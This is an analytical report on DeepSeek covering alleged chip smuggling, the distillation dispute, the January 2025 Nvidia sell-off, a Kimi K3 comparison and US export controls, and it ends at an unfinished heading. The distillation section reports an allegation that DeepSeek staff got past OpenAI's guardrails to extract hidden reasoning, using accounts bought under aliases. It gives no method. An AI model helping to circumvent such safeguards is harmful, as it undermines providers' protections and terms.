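The first came from The Information, an American technology publication, which cited unnamed sources. According to Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025), the sources said that buyers installed the chips in data centres in countries where Nvidia could sell them, waited for the server makers to inspect the installations, then took them apart and shipped the chips to China. The Decoder adds that smugglers reportedly preferred servers with eight chips because these are easier to move. Nvidia told Tom's Hardware that it had seen no evidence of such "phantom datacenters"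 and that the idea seemed "far-fetched", but that it would pursue any tip.

In February 2026 a senior US official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its forthcoming model on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, probably in a data centre in Inner Mongolia, and was likely to remove technical signs of this before release (*China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban*, 2026). The official would not explain how the government knew.

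A different kind of evidence appeared in November 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained* describes a "fingerprinting" technique that researchers used to identify the type of GPU behind open models. The researchers concluded that DeepSeek and other Chinese developers had used Blackwells. Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026) covers the same research. Other people can download the same weights and in principle test this claim, but nobody outside the government can test the official's statement.

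A fingerprint of this kind can at best identify the chip, not how many chips a developer has, where they are or who owns them. Location matters legally because, as Reuters reported in June 2025, US rules still allowed most Chinese companies to rent Nvidia's best chips in data centres abroad. DeepSeek could have used Blackwells this way without smuggling any. Counting Nvidia chips also no longer covers all the chips DeepSeek uses. *DeepSeek Opts for Huawei Chips to Train Some Models*, by Liu and Osawa, cites three people who said the company had decided to train some smaller models on Huawei's chips while keeping Nvidia's for the largest.

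### The distillation dispute

Distillation means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. DeepSeek openly does this with its own models. It improved V3 this way and fine-tuned six smaller Qwen and Llama models on about 800,000 examples, most of them reasoning from R1's training. The dispute is about whether it also distilled American models, whose terms of service forbid using their outputs to build competitors.

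A developer can send a large number of questions to a stronger model, record the answers and train its own model to produce similar ones. Thompson wrote on 27 January 2025 that people assumed the practice was widespread, and that providers could stop it only by cutting off access, for example by blocking IP addresses or limiting how many questions a user can send. He did not claim to know that DeepSeek had copied OpenAI's or Anthropic's models, but thought "it would be odd if they didn't".

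OpenAI itself made the accusation that month. Patel and colleagues also wrote that some of DeepSeek's data "seems to be" from OpenAI's models. In its April report, the House committee gave a more detailed version, quoting OpenAI as saying that DeepSeek employees had "circumvented guardrails in OpenAI's models to extract reasoning outputs". CyberScoop reports that an internal OpenAI review found this, and that American companies told the committee that DeepSeek employees had used aliases and international banking channels to buy dozens of accounts.

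Extracting reasoning would have mattered more than collecting ordinary answers. OpenAI hid o1's full reasoning and showed ChatGPT users only a summary, so a competitor could not collect the original steps just by paying for access. If OpenAI is right, DeepSeek found a way to obtain some of those steps.

DeepSeek gave its fullest response in the *Nature* supplement. It says that V3's base model learned only from ordinary web pages and e-books, with no synthetic data. It admits that some of those pages contained "a significant number of OpenAI-model-generated answers", from which the model may have learned indirectly. It also says it did not intentionally add synthetic data from OpenAI in the last phase of pretraining.

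This statement covers only pretraining. OpenAI's accusation concerns reasoning outputs, which would be most useful in the later stages that turned V3 into R1. According to the article that *Scientific American* reprinted, DeepSeek's researchers told *Nature*'s referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models.

The dates limit how much accidental copying could explain. DeepSeek gives July 2024 as the end of the base model's knowledge, two months before OpenAI released o1-preview. Web pages from before July could contain plenty of text from GPT-4 and other chat models, but no answers from o1. If the July date is right, o1 could have influenced R1 only through data used in later training, which a developer chooses much more deliberately than web pages.

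The accusations grew broader in 2026. In a February memo to the House committee, OpenAI complained of an imbalance between Chinese models and American companies that charge for their premium services (Taipei Times, 2026). It also warned that safeguards against misuse in biology and chemistry often disappear when a competitor copies a model's capabilities. Anthropic accused DeepSeek of distilling its Claude models the same month. In September, three US security agencies named DeepSeek among six Chinese companies engaged in "industrial-scale" distillation, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Reuters later reported that Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique in talks that July. Distillation is a standard technique, but this defense does not address the charge that DeepSeek used false identities to do it.

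### What the providers' logs can show

Readers of DeepSeek's papers had no evidence that could settle whether DeepSeek had collected a stronger model's answers to train R1. R1's weights do not include a list of its training texts. If R1 writes like ChatGPT, it may have learned this from answers DeepSeek bought or from answers other people posted online. Only the company that runs the stronger model can see who asked it questions, how many they asked and whether the questions looked like an attempt to collect training data.

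Even with its own logs, a provider has to connect accounts under false names to DeepSeek, perhaps through payments or network addresses. It then has to infer that DeepSeek trained on the answers, since a developer might question a competitor's model only to test it or compare it with its own. DeepSeek's training data would show whether it did, but DeepSeek has not published that data.

OpenAI also had a reason to stress copying, because R1 offered similar performance at a twenty-seventh of o1's price, and DeepSeek had an equally strong reason to deny it. An independent examiner with access to both companies' records could determine whether copying occurred, but the public has only the companies' accounts.

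### How much copying would have helped

DeepSeek's experiments with its smaller models give some idea of how much a stronger teacher helps. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen model that it trained by reinforcement learning solved 47.0% of the AIME 2024 problems. A Qwen model of the same size that it instead fine-tuned on the examples from R1's training solved 72.6%. Anyone who saw only the second model and did not know about the teacher would have greatly overestimated what DeepSeek could achieve with reinforcement learning at that size.

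The same mistake is possible with R1, but R1-Zero's score limits how large it could be. R1-Zero, which by DeepSeek's account had no worked examples of reasoning to learn from, scored 77.9% on the same test, compared with 79.8% for R1. Even if every reasoning example in R1's later training had come from o1, those examples would explain only a small part of R1's result in competition mathematics. They could have contributed more to R1's readable style and to subjects where a program cannot easily check the answer.

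The base model, V3, is harder to assess. It was good enough for reinforcement learning to work, and some of that quality may have come from text on the web that other companies' models generated. American developers train on the same web, so this would not distinguish DeepSeek from them. Thompson thought it likely that DeepSeek had also deliberately distilled GPT-4o and Claude to get good text for V3. If so, the $5.576 million is still the cost of computing for the final run, but another developer without those models' outputs might need more computing, or more paid experts, to reach the same level.

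Distillation matters most for predicting what DeepSeek would do next. A developer that depends on a stronger model's outputs may fall behind if the provider cuts off access, and would struggle to overtake that model by copying alone. A developer that can produce good reasoning data itself has neither problem. The importance of distillation was still disputed in November 2026, when an unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington considered it the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Measuring its effect on R1 would require retraining the model without the disputed data, and only DeepSeek knows exactly which data to leave out.

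## Why stock markets reacted a week after the release

DeepSeek disclosed nothing further about the cost of V3 or R1 between R1's release on 20 January 2025 and 27 January, when Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value. Investors could have read the same papers a week earlier, so DeepSeek's secrecy cannot explain the timing of the market's reaction.

### From the release to the sale

- Monday 20 January: DeepSeek released R1. American exchanges did not trade that day because of a public holiday.
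- Tuesday 21 January: Ben Thompson covered R1 in his newsletter Stratechery. Later that week, shares such as SoftBank's rose on news of a plan to invest up to $500 billion in American AI infrastructure.
- Thursday 23 January: Alexandr Wang made his claim about 50,000 H100s on television.
- Friday 24 January: Jeffrey Emanuel, a former investment analyst, began writing a blog post of nearly 12,000 words arguing that Nvidia was overvalued. Nvidia's shares still ended the week higher, according to MarketWatch.
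- Saturday 25 January: Emanuel published the essay. In the morning 35 people were reading it, and by night 1,500 were reading it at any one moment. Investors with millions of followers had shared it by then.
- Sunday 26 January: DeepSeek's app overtook ChatGPT as the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store, by the dating of Zhao (2025), in *Open-source Generative AI and Firm Value*.
- Monday 27 January: Nvidia opened about 12.5% down and closed 17% down, the largest one-day loss of market value that any company had suffered.

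The essay and the app's rise both came on a weekend, so investors had time to read and worry before they could trade in New York. Almost three quarters of Nvidia's fall had happened by the time the market opened on Monday, so many sellers seem to have decided to sell before then.

The wider public noticed even later. Huynh, Tian and Rodríguez (2026), in *Group Dynamics of Engagement with AI Topics on Bluesky*, tracked posts about DeepSeek in 17 communities on the social network Bluesky. Posts rose slightly after 20 January among people in AI research, computing and engineering, while groups further from the subject stayed largely quiet until 27 January. In nearly all the groups with enough data, activity peaked on 28 January, as did American searches for DeepSeek. Much of the public interest therefore came after the fall in share prices and cannot have caused it.

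### What fell and what rose

Taboga reports that Nvidia fell 17.0%, the SOX index of chip companies 9.1%, the Nasdaq 100 3.0% and the broader S&P 500 1.5%. He measures from the close on Friday 24 January to the close on Monday 27 January, so the figures cover only Monday's trading. He warns that the returns are unadjusted and come from a period when many companies were reporting earnings, and he does not try to separate DeepSeek's effect from that of other news.

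An event study can remove some of the general market movement. Zhao's calculates an abnormal return for each share and day,

abnormal return = R − (a + b × M + s × S + h × H),

where R is the share's actual return, M is the return on the whole market, S is how much small companies outperformed large ones, and H is how much shares with low prices relative to their book value outperformed the others. The coefficients describe how the share usually moves with each factor. Zhao added up these returns from 21 to 28 January. AI developers and their hardware suppliers lost 4.6% on average. Among other companies, those that had mentioned generative AI in their earnings calls gained about 1.2% more than those that had not.

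The average loss of 4.6% is much smaller than Nvidia's, probably because the group covers the whole computer and chip industries, including companies that sell little to AI developers. The paper is marked preliminary, and its window includes the infrastructure announcement. But the design is reasonably sound, since the gain for likely users of AI did not appear in the days before the release and did not reverse over the following month. Investors seem to have concluded that AI would become cheaper, which would help its buyers at the expense of its sellers.

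Monday's prices fit this too. Thompson wrote that day in Stratechery that Meta would gain most from cheaper AI and that Google was probably worse off. Meta rose 1.9% and Google's parent company, Alphabet, fell 4.2%.

The journalist Timothy B. Lee proposed a different cause in Understanding AI's *I don't believe DeepSeek crashed Nvidia's stock*. Later on Monday, Donald Trump announced plans for tariffs on chips made in Taiwan, where Nvidia's chips are made. Lee suspected that someone had tipped off traders about the plans, but admitted he could not prove it. He pointed out that Nvidia's shares did not fall again after the announcement.

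The range of companies that fell fits fear of lower demand for computing better than it fits a leak about chip tariffs, although some traders may also have been worried about tariffs. Constellation Energy, which planned to restart a nuclear plant to supply Microsoft's data centres, lost 20.8%, according to the Milwaukee Independent. A tariff on chips would do little direct harm to a power company. It would raise costs for Meta and Amazon, which buy many chips, but neither company's shares fell.

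### Three explanations for the delay

Many investors had probably not read DeepSeek's papers. Emanuel told MarketWatch that nobody on Wall Street seemed to have noticed R1, and hedge funds paid him $1,000 an hour for his views over the following week. MarketWatch also found that, as of 31 January, 61 of 67 analysts rated Nvidia a buy and none rated it a sell. Every analyst had heard of DeepSeek by then, so the ratings are weak evidence that they had overlooked it. Most evidently disagreed with Emanuel about what it meant.

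Even someone who had read the papers could fail to predict how people would respond when they learned the facts all at once. On 21 January Thompson wrote about R1's training method, its low cost and what it implied for export controls. Six days later he admitted that he had "totally failed to anticipate" the broader implications, particularly for the debate about the United States and China. He compared this with Huawei's Mate 60 Pro, a 2023 phone with an advanced Chinese-made chip. He had known for more than a year that the manufacturer could make such chips, and had been surprised only by how strongly Washington reacted.

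Even investors who had read the papers may have waited for others to reach the same conclusion. A fund that decided on 26 December that Nvidia was overvalued could profit from betting against it only once others agreed. Until then, every rise in the share price would cost the fund money, and the shares had gained 171% in 2024. A widely shared essay can prompt investors to act without containing any new facts, because each reader learns that many others are considering the same facts.

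Emanuel's essay was largely of this kind. It added DeepSeek's efficiency to older worries, such as a shortage of training data and Nvidia's largest customers designing their own chips. Willison (2025) called it excellent and listed the advantages the essay credited to Nvidia, including reliable drivers, the CUDA programming system and fast connections between chips. The Bloomberg columnist Matt Levine thought it might be the most influential report ever written in favour of betting against a share.

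Only trading records could show how many people sold because of the essay. Emanuel suspected that Nvidia's employees had sold, because San Jose, near the company's headquarters, had more readers than any other city on Saturday night. Morningstar's *Tech Stocks Slide on Chinese AI Disruption* reported that the Dutch chip-equipment makers ASML and ASM fell 7% and 12%, which Nvidia employees selling their own shares would not explain.

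A third possibility is that investors were waiting for evidence that the papers could not provide. According to Taboga, markets reacted once adoption data and outside analyses had circulated. DeepSeek had chosen and run its own tests, but it did not control the Chatbot Arena rankings or how many people downloaded its app. By 24 January, R1 shared first place in Chatbot Arena's style-corrected ranking, and more than one million people downloaded the app that weekend.

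This evidence mattered because a low training cost is important to investors only if the model is good. According to Understanding AI, V3 had seemed much like earlier open models from Meta and Mistral when it came out in December: impressive, but not quite at the frontier. R1 was the first DeepSeek model to combine low cost with abilities close to o1's. Investors therefore had only four trading days before the sell-off to react to that combination, rather than the month since V3's release.

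Popularity alone was no reason to sell Nvidia, though, since a chatbot with more users needs more chips. The downloads were bad news for OpenAI and a sign that R1 was good, but investors still had to rely on the cost figure from December to conclude that the world needed fewer chips. The app's ranking was also a poor guide to DeepSeek's future as a service. SemiAnalysis found four months later that traffic to DeepSeek's website had fallen since the release, while use of R1 and V3 on other companies' servers had grown nearly 20-fold.

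Google's reasoning model is a partial test of these explanations. Lee (2025), in *Google's new "thinking" model isn't quite as good as o1*, called the release of Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking on 19 December one of the month's most underrated announcements. Patel and colleagues argued that Google's model was as good as R1 and cheaper, but had received "none of the hype". If they were right, the attention R1 received had little to do with its ability or price.

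But Google's December version was clearly weaker than R1. According to *Gemini Thinks Faster*, it scored 58.6% on the science test GPQA Diamond, against 71.5% for R1. A version that beat R1, scoring 74.2%, did not come out until 21 January. The price comparison was also premature, because Google was offering the model for free and had not announced a price, as Latent Space's *Why o3-mini had to be free* noted that week.

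The January version is the better comparison, and it did not upset the market either. Google had published no training cost, so investors could not learn from the release how many chips such a model needs. Google was also an American company that people expected to be near the frontier. The comparison suggests that investors were reacting to more than a cheap, capable model, but it cannot separate the effect of the cost figure from the surprise that the model was Chinese.

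The three explanations are compatible, and each probably accounts for part of the delay. Most investors had not studied V3, R1 gave them a reason to, and over the weekend they saw that others were doing the same. The $500 billion infrastructure plan may also have hidden an earlier reaction the week before. Some investors could have been selling Nvidia because of R1 while others bought it because of the plan. SoftBank's shares had also risen on the plan, then lost those gains by 28 January (Fortune, 2025).

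### Would cheaper models need fewer chips?

The investors who sold on Monday inferred that powerful models could cost less. Vey-Sern Ling, a managing director at the bank Union Bancaire Privée, told Fortune (2025) that this could "potentially derail the investment case for the entire AI supply chain". That case depended on heavy spending by a handful of large technology companies. If those companies could get equally good models with fewer chips, they might cut their orders.

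The argument was weak partly because its starting figure left out the cost of DeepSeek's research. Even a correct figure would not have been enough to establish the conclusion, which also depends on how much AI people use once it becomes cheaper.

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, made this point on the night before the sale or early that day, in a post that began "Jevons paradox strikes again!" The economist William Stanley Jevons had observed in the nineteenth century that more efficient steam engines increased Britain's use of coal, because they made steam power worthwhile for more purposes. Whether this happens depends on how strongly demand responds to price. Suppose the chip time needed for each token falls by a factor of k, the price falls by the same factor, and use rises by k^e. Total demand for chip time then changes by a factor of

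k^e ÷ k = k^(e − 1).

If costs fall tenfold and the price elasticity of demand (e) is 1.2, people use about 16 times as many tokens and need 58% more chip time. If e is 0.8, they use about six times as many tokens and need 37% less chip time. Cheaper AI therefore raises demand for chips only if e is above 1, and in January 2025 nobody could be sure that it was.

Understanding AI expected demand to rise strongly as computing costs fell, as it had for sixty years. Patel and colleagues thought people were exaggerating the Jevons paradox, but that it was closer to the truth than the fear of a chip glut. They said new models were already affecting the prices of Nvidia's H100 and H200. This was the most direct evidence anyone offered that week, although the public part of their article gives no figures.

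Another reply, which did not depend on prices, was that a shift from ordinary chat models to reasoning models like R1 raises the computing needed for each question, because reasoning models get better answers by writing more tokens. Nvidia made this argument in its own defence, saying that running such models "requires significant numbers of Nvidia GPUs". Amodei expected training to need more computing too. He said at Davos that developers had only begun to put computing into reinforcement learning, and that this stage might eventually use more than pretraining.

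Neither reply rules out losses for Nvidia's shareholders. Thompson accepted both, but he also thought DeepSeek had shown that careful engineering could replace some of Nvidia's most expensive hardware, particularly its fast connections between chips. Developers might buy more chips in total but choose cheaper ones, or run finished models on chips from AMD. He concluded that Nvidia was "not going anywhere" but that its share price had not reflected this uncertainty.

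### What happened to demand

Demand for Nvidia's chips kept growing. According to Taboga, the company's quarterly revenue rose 86%, from $44 billion in the three months to April 2025 to $82 billion a year later. On OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to AI models, weekly use grew from 0.53 trillion tokens in January 2025 to 58 trillion in July 2026. The four leading American developers' share of this traffic fell from 64% to 23%, but their closed models processed nearly 40 times as many tokens as in January 2025. OpenRouter's own growth as a business inflates these numbers, so they are a rough guide to overall AI use.

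Model prices also kept falling. On 31 July 2026 DeepSeek released V4 Flash, which handles large amounts of code for pennies. The Axios article *DeepSeek's new bargain model accelerates AI's race to zero* (2026) noted that technology companies were still spending hundreds of billions of dollars on computing. Investors who sold Nvidia because they expected cheaper models to reduce its sales were wrong about the next year and a half.

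Nvidia's later growth does not prove that selling in January 2025 was irrational. If investors saw a one-in-three chance that the company would turn out to be worth half as much, that risk alone would justify a fall of about 17%. There would still be a two-in-three chance that the company would keep growing as it did.

A fall of that size also required only a small change in expectations. In a simple valuation formula,

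price = next year's profit ÷ (r − g),

where r is the yearly return that investors require and g is the yearly growth in profit that they expect to continue indefinitely. Emanuel objected to valuing Nvidia at 30 times its profit, which implies that r − g is 3.33%. If the price falls by 17%, it is 24.9 times profit and r − g is 4.02%. Investors who lowered their expectation of long-term growth by 0.7 percentage points would therefore have been consistent in selling. The Bank of England's *All chips in!* (2025) made a related point that October, noting that the prices of AI shares often imply high growth in earnings and that this growth is uncertain.

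The timing of Nvidia's fall is harder to defend than its size. V3's cost had been public for a month and R1's scores for a week, so Nvidia was either too expensive on Friday or too cheap on Monday, unless the weekend's news about adoption justified a loss of almost $600 billion. That seems unlikely, because the news mostly suggested that more people would use AI. On 28 January, *Wall Street defiant after brutal tech selloff* (Confino, 2025) already reported the view that the reaction was "overdone".

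### Kimi K3 in July 2026

On 16 July 2026 another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, released Kimi K3, which ranked third on an index of model capability run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. This time stock prices moved immediately. Taboga compares the two reactions, measuring the one to K3 from the close on 15 July to the close on 17 July.

| | R1, January 2025 | Kimi K3, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
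| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| SOX chip index | −9.1% | −5.8% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| Amazon | +0.2% | −3.0% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
| MiniMax | no figure | −17.1% |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | no figure | −35.1% |

The broad indices fell by almost the same amount, but different companies lost the most. Taboga attributes the difference to price. Moonshot charged $15 per million output tokens for K3, half as much as OpenAI charged for GPT-5.6 Sol, but K3 used so many tokens that running it through the whole benchmark index cost only 29% less than running Sol, and 3.8 times as much as running xAI's slightly weaker Grok 4.5. K3 therefore gave investors little reason to think that AI needed fewer chips, but it was a new competitor for companies selling similar models. Zhipu had made the highest-scoring open model before K3 and had no large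 business in other fields. Alibaba also develops open models, but it has plenty of other income, and its shares hardly fell.

The comparison is incomplete because Zhipu and MiniMax were not listed on the stock exchange until January 2026. R1 might have hurt them just as badly a year earlier, but they had no share prices then. Companies that traded on both occasions allow a firmer comparison. Nvidia's shares fell far more after R1 than after K3, while shares in Meta and Amazon, which buy its chips, fell only after K3.

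Other news makes the July figures even harder to interpret than the January ones, because chip shares were already falling and the war between the United States and Iran had escalated again. InternetUA's *Китайська модель Kimi K3 від Moonshot AI обвалила акції чипмейкерів США* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Wall Street Journal story, says that K3 revived the fear that cheap Chinese models would reduce demand for chips, and that the chip index lost about 10% that week. If this is the index Taboga used, it had already fallen about 4% before his window began, so K3 cannot have caused the whole decline.

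Some of Zhipu's fall may also have come before Moonshot released K3. TechWeb's *智谱跌超28% MiniMax跌超15%* (2026) reports that Zhipu lost 28.5% on 17 July alone, which means it had lost about 9% of its value the day before. ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot is creating new winners and losers in the AI trade* (2026) says Moonshot unveiled K3 on the 17th, though that date may reflect a time-zone difference.

Investors also disagreed about what K3 meant for chips. ChinaTechNews reported that shares in the Chinese chipmaker SMIC rose as much as 5.4% the following Monday because investors expected competition between AI developers to increase spending on computing. Moonshot soon ran short of capacity and paused new subscriptions.

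The quick reaction to K3 fits the idea that investors in January 2025 had been waiting for one another. By July 2026 they all knew that a Chinese model could move the market, and within days they were comparing K3 with DeepSeek, so they didn't need a viral essay to know that others were watching. But Artificial Analysis also published its independent assessment on 17 July, a day after the release, so investors who wanted outside evidence of K3's quality got that quickly too.

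## How governments and their advisers read DeepSeek

On 7 October 2022, more than two years before investors noticed DeepSeek, the Biden administration restricted exports of the most powerful AI chips to China. It expected Chinese developers to fall well behind without them. Many people took R1 as proof that the restrictions had failed, but whether they were right depends on which chips the rule stopped and when.

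### The gap in the 2022 rule

Within a few months of R1's release, Gregory Allen wrote *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. He interviewed officials and people in the chip industry for the report.

The rule covered chips that exceeded both of two thresholds, one for processing power and one for the speed at which chips exchange data. Officials knew this would stop Nvidia from selling the A100 and the upcoming H100 to China. They expected Chinese customers to fall back on the V100, a chip from 2017. They also considered that Nvidia might design a new chip that stayed under one of the thresholds, but assumed this would take several years, as new chips usually do.

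Nvidia needed far less time, because it could alter chips it had already made. Manufacturing defects are common, so chip designers include spare parts and tiny fuses that can switch off faulty parts. Nvidia blew fuses on finished A100s to slow the links between chips without changing their arithmetic speed, and sold them in China as the A800. The H800, which needed minor redesign, followed in March 2023.

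The outcome was very different from what officials expected. Nvidia rates the V100 at 125 trillion 16-bit operations per second, about an eighth of the H800's speed. At the utilisation DeepSeek achieved, V3's 55 days of pretraining would have taken about 14 months on the same number of V100s. The H800's slow links delayed DeepSeek much less. Their most visible effect was that DeepSeek set aside 15% of each chip's processing units for moving data. Engineers using Nvidia's own software later got about the same speed per chip from H100s, so the 2022 rule can hardly have slowed V3 much.

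Former officials told CSIS that the administration understood the problem by December 2022, but it did not change the thresholds to cover the A800, the H800 and similar chips from other companies until October 2023. If the former officials remember correctly, all of Nvidia's legal H800 sales to China came after the administration knew the rule was not working. DeepSeek was therefore probably able to get its H800s more because the administration was slow to change the rule than because it was unaware of the problem.

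Officials also kept adding restrictions until days before R1 came out. They limited exports of high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need, in December 2024, and on 15 January 2025 they tightened the rules on which companies could have advanced chips made abroad. They evidently did not think the existing limits were enough.

### Reactions in Washington

R1 came out on the day of President Trump's second inauguration, but leading politicians made their best-known remarks about it on 27 January, when Nvidia's shares fell. That day Trump told House Republicans near Miami that DeepSeek should be a "wake-up call for our industries", as The Hill's *Trump* reported. He added that it could be "very much a positive development", because companies might not have to spend so many billions.

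Chuck Schumer, the leader of the Senate's Democrats, spoke the same day about "today's announcement from China". He said people had called it AI's "Sputnik moment", a reference to the Soviet satellite that started the space race in 1957 (Congressional Record, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). DeepSeek had released R1 a week earlier and V3 a month earlier. In a longer speech the next day, he again placed the turning point "yesterday" (Senate Democrats, *Leader Schumer Floor Remarks On The Need To Expand Bipartisan Efforts*). The big news of 27 January was the fall in share prices, so Schumer was probably responding to the market's reaction rather than to anything DeepSeek had published.

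Politicians mostly saw DeepSeek as support for what they already wanted. Schumer said it was precisely why he had made AI a priority in the previous Congress. Trump, who had just announced the $500 billion infrastructure plan, wanted American companies to concentrate on winning. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, thought the country was "on the right track", according to Bloomberg Government's *China’s DeepSeek AI Model Triggers Urgency, Skepticism on Hill*.

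The journalist Meyer (2025) wrote in Fortune on 28 January that the Trump administration "appears to have been blindsided". This was an outsider's impression of a government that had been in office for eight days.

The evidence is firmer for one adviser to Congress. A witness from R Street, a free-market think tank, told a 2025 hearing on DeepSeek that he was "as stunned as all of you" by how fast China had caught up. Ten months earlier, in mid-2024, he had told another committee that America was lucky not to have to worry yet about a Chinese "Sputnik moment" in AI. His forecast was wrong, but little that DeepSeek had published by then contradicted it.

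None of this shows what government analysts knew about DeepSeek. Politicians' speeches do not reliably reflect what their intelligence agencies have told them, and agencies do not normally publish their warnings. In December, an analyst could have written an accurate report on V3 that no senator read.

### The Huawei phone

Washington had a similar surprise in August 2023, when Huawei, the Chinese electronics company, released the Mate 60 Pro while Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary, was visiting China. SMIC, China's most advanced chipmaker, had made the phone's main chip with a 7-nanometre process. The process was some years behind the world's best, but ahead of what many people in Washington thought a Chinese factory could do under US export controls. Commentators quickly called the chip proof that the controls had failed.

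According to CSIS, SMIC had been producing 7-nanometre chips since July 2021, more than a year before the Biden administration first restricted chipmaking equipment. Specialists such as Ben Thompson already knew this when the phone came out.

People made the same mistake about timing with the phone and with R1. They assumed that a capability was as new as the product that made it famous, and then blamed rules that had come into force after the company acquired what it needed. SMIC could make 7-nanometre chips before the equipment controls existed. DeepSeek trained V3 on chips it had probably received before October 2023. DeepSeek should have been the easier case to get right, because its public report named the chips and gave the GPU hours, whereas Huawei had not explained how the phone's chip was made.

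A single impressive product is also weak evidence of how many its maker can produce. Allen's sources put SMIC's output of 7-nanometre wafers at about 20,000 a month, with low yields. Each wafer had room for roughly 80 of Huawei's AI chips, but only about 16 worked fully. The Mate 60 Pro showed that SMIC could make 7-nanometre chips, but not whether it could make enough to equip large data centres. Similarly, R1's test scores did not show how many users DeepSeek could serve.

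Heim and Huang, two AI policy researchers who wrote about R1 for ChinaTalk in January 2025, think DeepSeek chose inauguration day to shake public confidence in American leadership, as Huawei had chosen Raimondo's visit. This is possible, but the date is their only evidence, and the release didn't unsettle Americans until a week later. The Chinese New Year holiday began on 28 January, and a company that wanted to release its model before the holiday would have picked much the same week.

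### Had the controls failed?

Allen, Heim and Huang all recognised that the $5.576 million figure excluded the cost of earlier experiments. They disagreed with other commentators about what V3 and R1 meant for policy.

Chinese state media presented DeepSeek as a victory over the controls. CSIS quotes one outlet saying that "breaking through U.S. tech restrictions is not impossible". The law professor Angela Zhang argued that the United States had "inadvertently spurred" Chinese developers' innovation by limiting their access to advanced chips.

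Heim and Huang thought it was too early to judge the export controls. In their view, real restrictions on AI chips began only in October 2023, because until then Chinese companies could legally buy the H800, which was about as good as the H100 for DeepSeek's purposes. Controls also take effect slowly, since existing data centres keep running. Chinese companies were still using ones with tens of thousands of chips bought earlier, while American companies were building ones with hundreds of thousands. Heim and Huang expected the real test to come when Chinese developers had to replace their chips or add more.

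Part of this dispute arises because people who said that "export controls" had failed or were working often treated the October 2022 and October 2023 rules as one policy. The 2022 rule clearly failed to keep good training chips out of China, as Allen, Heim and Huang all agree. But V3 provides almost no evidence about whether the 2023 rule worked if DeepSeek already had its H800s by then.

Allen rejects the idea that the controls caused DeepSeek's efficiency, for three reasons:

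- Every leading developer was already trying to save computing, and had a strong financial reason to.
- The right comparison is with what Chinese developers would have achieved with unlimited chips, and they might have been ahead of the United States.
- Nvidia could not make enough chips to meet demand, so any chip it sold to China was one that another customer, usually an American one, did not get.

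The first reason bears most directly on Zhang's claim, and V3's design supports it. The 2022 rule left Chinese developers with chips that did arithmetic quickly but exchanged data slowly. DeepSeek still chose a mixture of experts, which needs less arithmetic but sends far more data between chips, when the obvious way to adapt was to choose a model that sends little. That design explains nearly all of V3's cost advantage over Llama 3.1 405B, so the rule made DeepSeek's biggest saving harder to achieve. The rule did prompt some clever workarounds, such as limiting each token to four servers. DeepSeek's older cluster, which saved money with cheaper chips and a simpler network, also dates from 2021, before there were any controls to adapt to.

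A weaker form of Zhang's argument still holds. A developer that expects to be short of chips for years has an extra reason to use less computation, however fast the links between its chips are. Testing this would require knowing what DeepSeek would have done with more chips.

### What Liang said about chips

In a July 2024 interview, Liang Wenfeng said that DeepSeek had no plans to raise money and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". He had an interest in seeing the bans lifted. But he spoke six months before R1, so he was not taking sides in the later argument, and a Chinese audience might have preferred to hear that the country could manage without American chips. His remark is good evidence that the controls were limiting DeepSeek's plans, though it does not show that they had limited V3, which DeepSeek may have had just enough H800s to train.

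Allen, Heim and Huang also read too much into another of Liang's remarks. Liang said that DeepSeek needed twice the computing power to get the same results, and that a gap in data efficiency doubled this again, to four times. CSIS describes a gap of "two to four times" as the penalty for using the H800 instead of the H100. Heim and Huang cite a fourfold computing disadvantage and link it to the export controls. But Liang attributed one of the two doublings to data, which better chips would not fix. The speeds that engineers measured on the two chips also rule out anything close to a twofold penalty for V3.

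### Efficiency and the value of chips

Heim and Huang argue that limiting China's supply of chips can still matter, even though DeepSeek did so much with 2,048 of them. In their account, better algorithms have an "access effect", which lets small developers do what only large ones could do before, and a "performance effect", which lets large developers use the same methods to go further. With V3's published design, the GPU hours that Meta spent on Llama 3.1 405B would be enough for a training run eleven times as large as V3's, so DeepSeek's openness also helped its American competitors.

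Heim and Huang also argue that a shortage of chips does more harm to a whole industry than to a single training run. By their figures, AI companies use 60% to 80% of their computing power to run models for users, and developers also need computing power to generate training data. They expected DeepSeek to struggle with a surge of users. After R1, DeepSeek suffered widespread outages and had to stop new sign-ups for a time. DeepSeek blamed cyberattacks, but Allen thinks a lack of capacity is far more likely.

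Even if Allen is right about the outages, they are weak evidence that the controls worked. He also reports that OpenAI had to limit use of GPT-4.5 because it had too few chips, even though no export rule applied to the company.

The test that Heim and Huang proposed has not produced a clear result. A US government evaluation in spring 2026 put the best Chinese models about eight months behind the best American ones, so Chinese developers had neither collapsed nor caught up. The restrictions also did not stay in place long enough for a clean test. Trump later allowed Nvidia to sell China the H200, a stronger chip than the H800 that the United States had barred in 2023. In Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer Floor Remarks On Donald Trump’s Reckless Decision*, Schumer called this selling out America. Chinese developers may also have rented or smuggled banned chips, so nobody can say how far behind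 they would be if the rules had worked as intended.

Allen attributes the weak results to poor execution. News of the plan to restrict high-bandwidth memory leaked in August 2024, four months before it took effect, and industry sources told him that Huawei used the time to stockpile more than a year's supply. Officials told him that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had made more than two million AI chip dies, the pieces of silicon at the centre of chips, for companies secretly acting for Huawei. The US agency that enforces export controls had fewer than 600 employees and a budget of just under $200 million to police all kinds of sensitive goods, not only chips. These are reasons to doubt that the government would have noticed violations quickly, even if it had judged DeepSeek perfectly.

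### Testing the models

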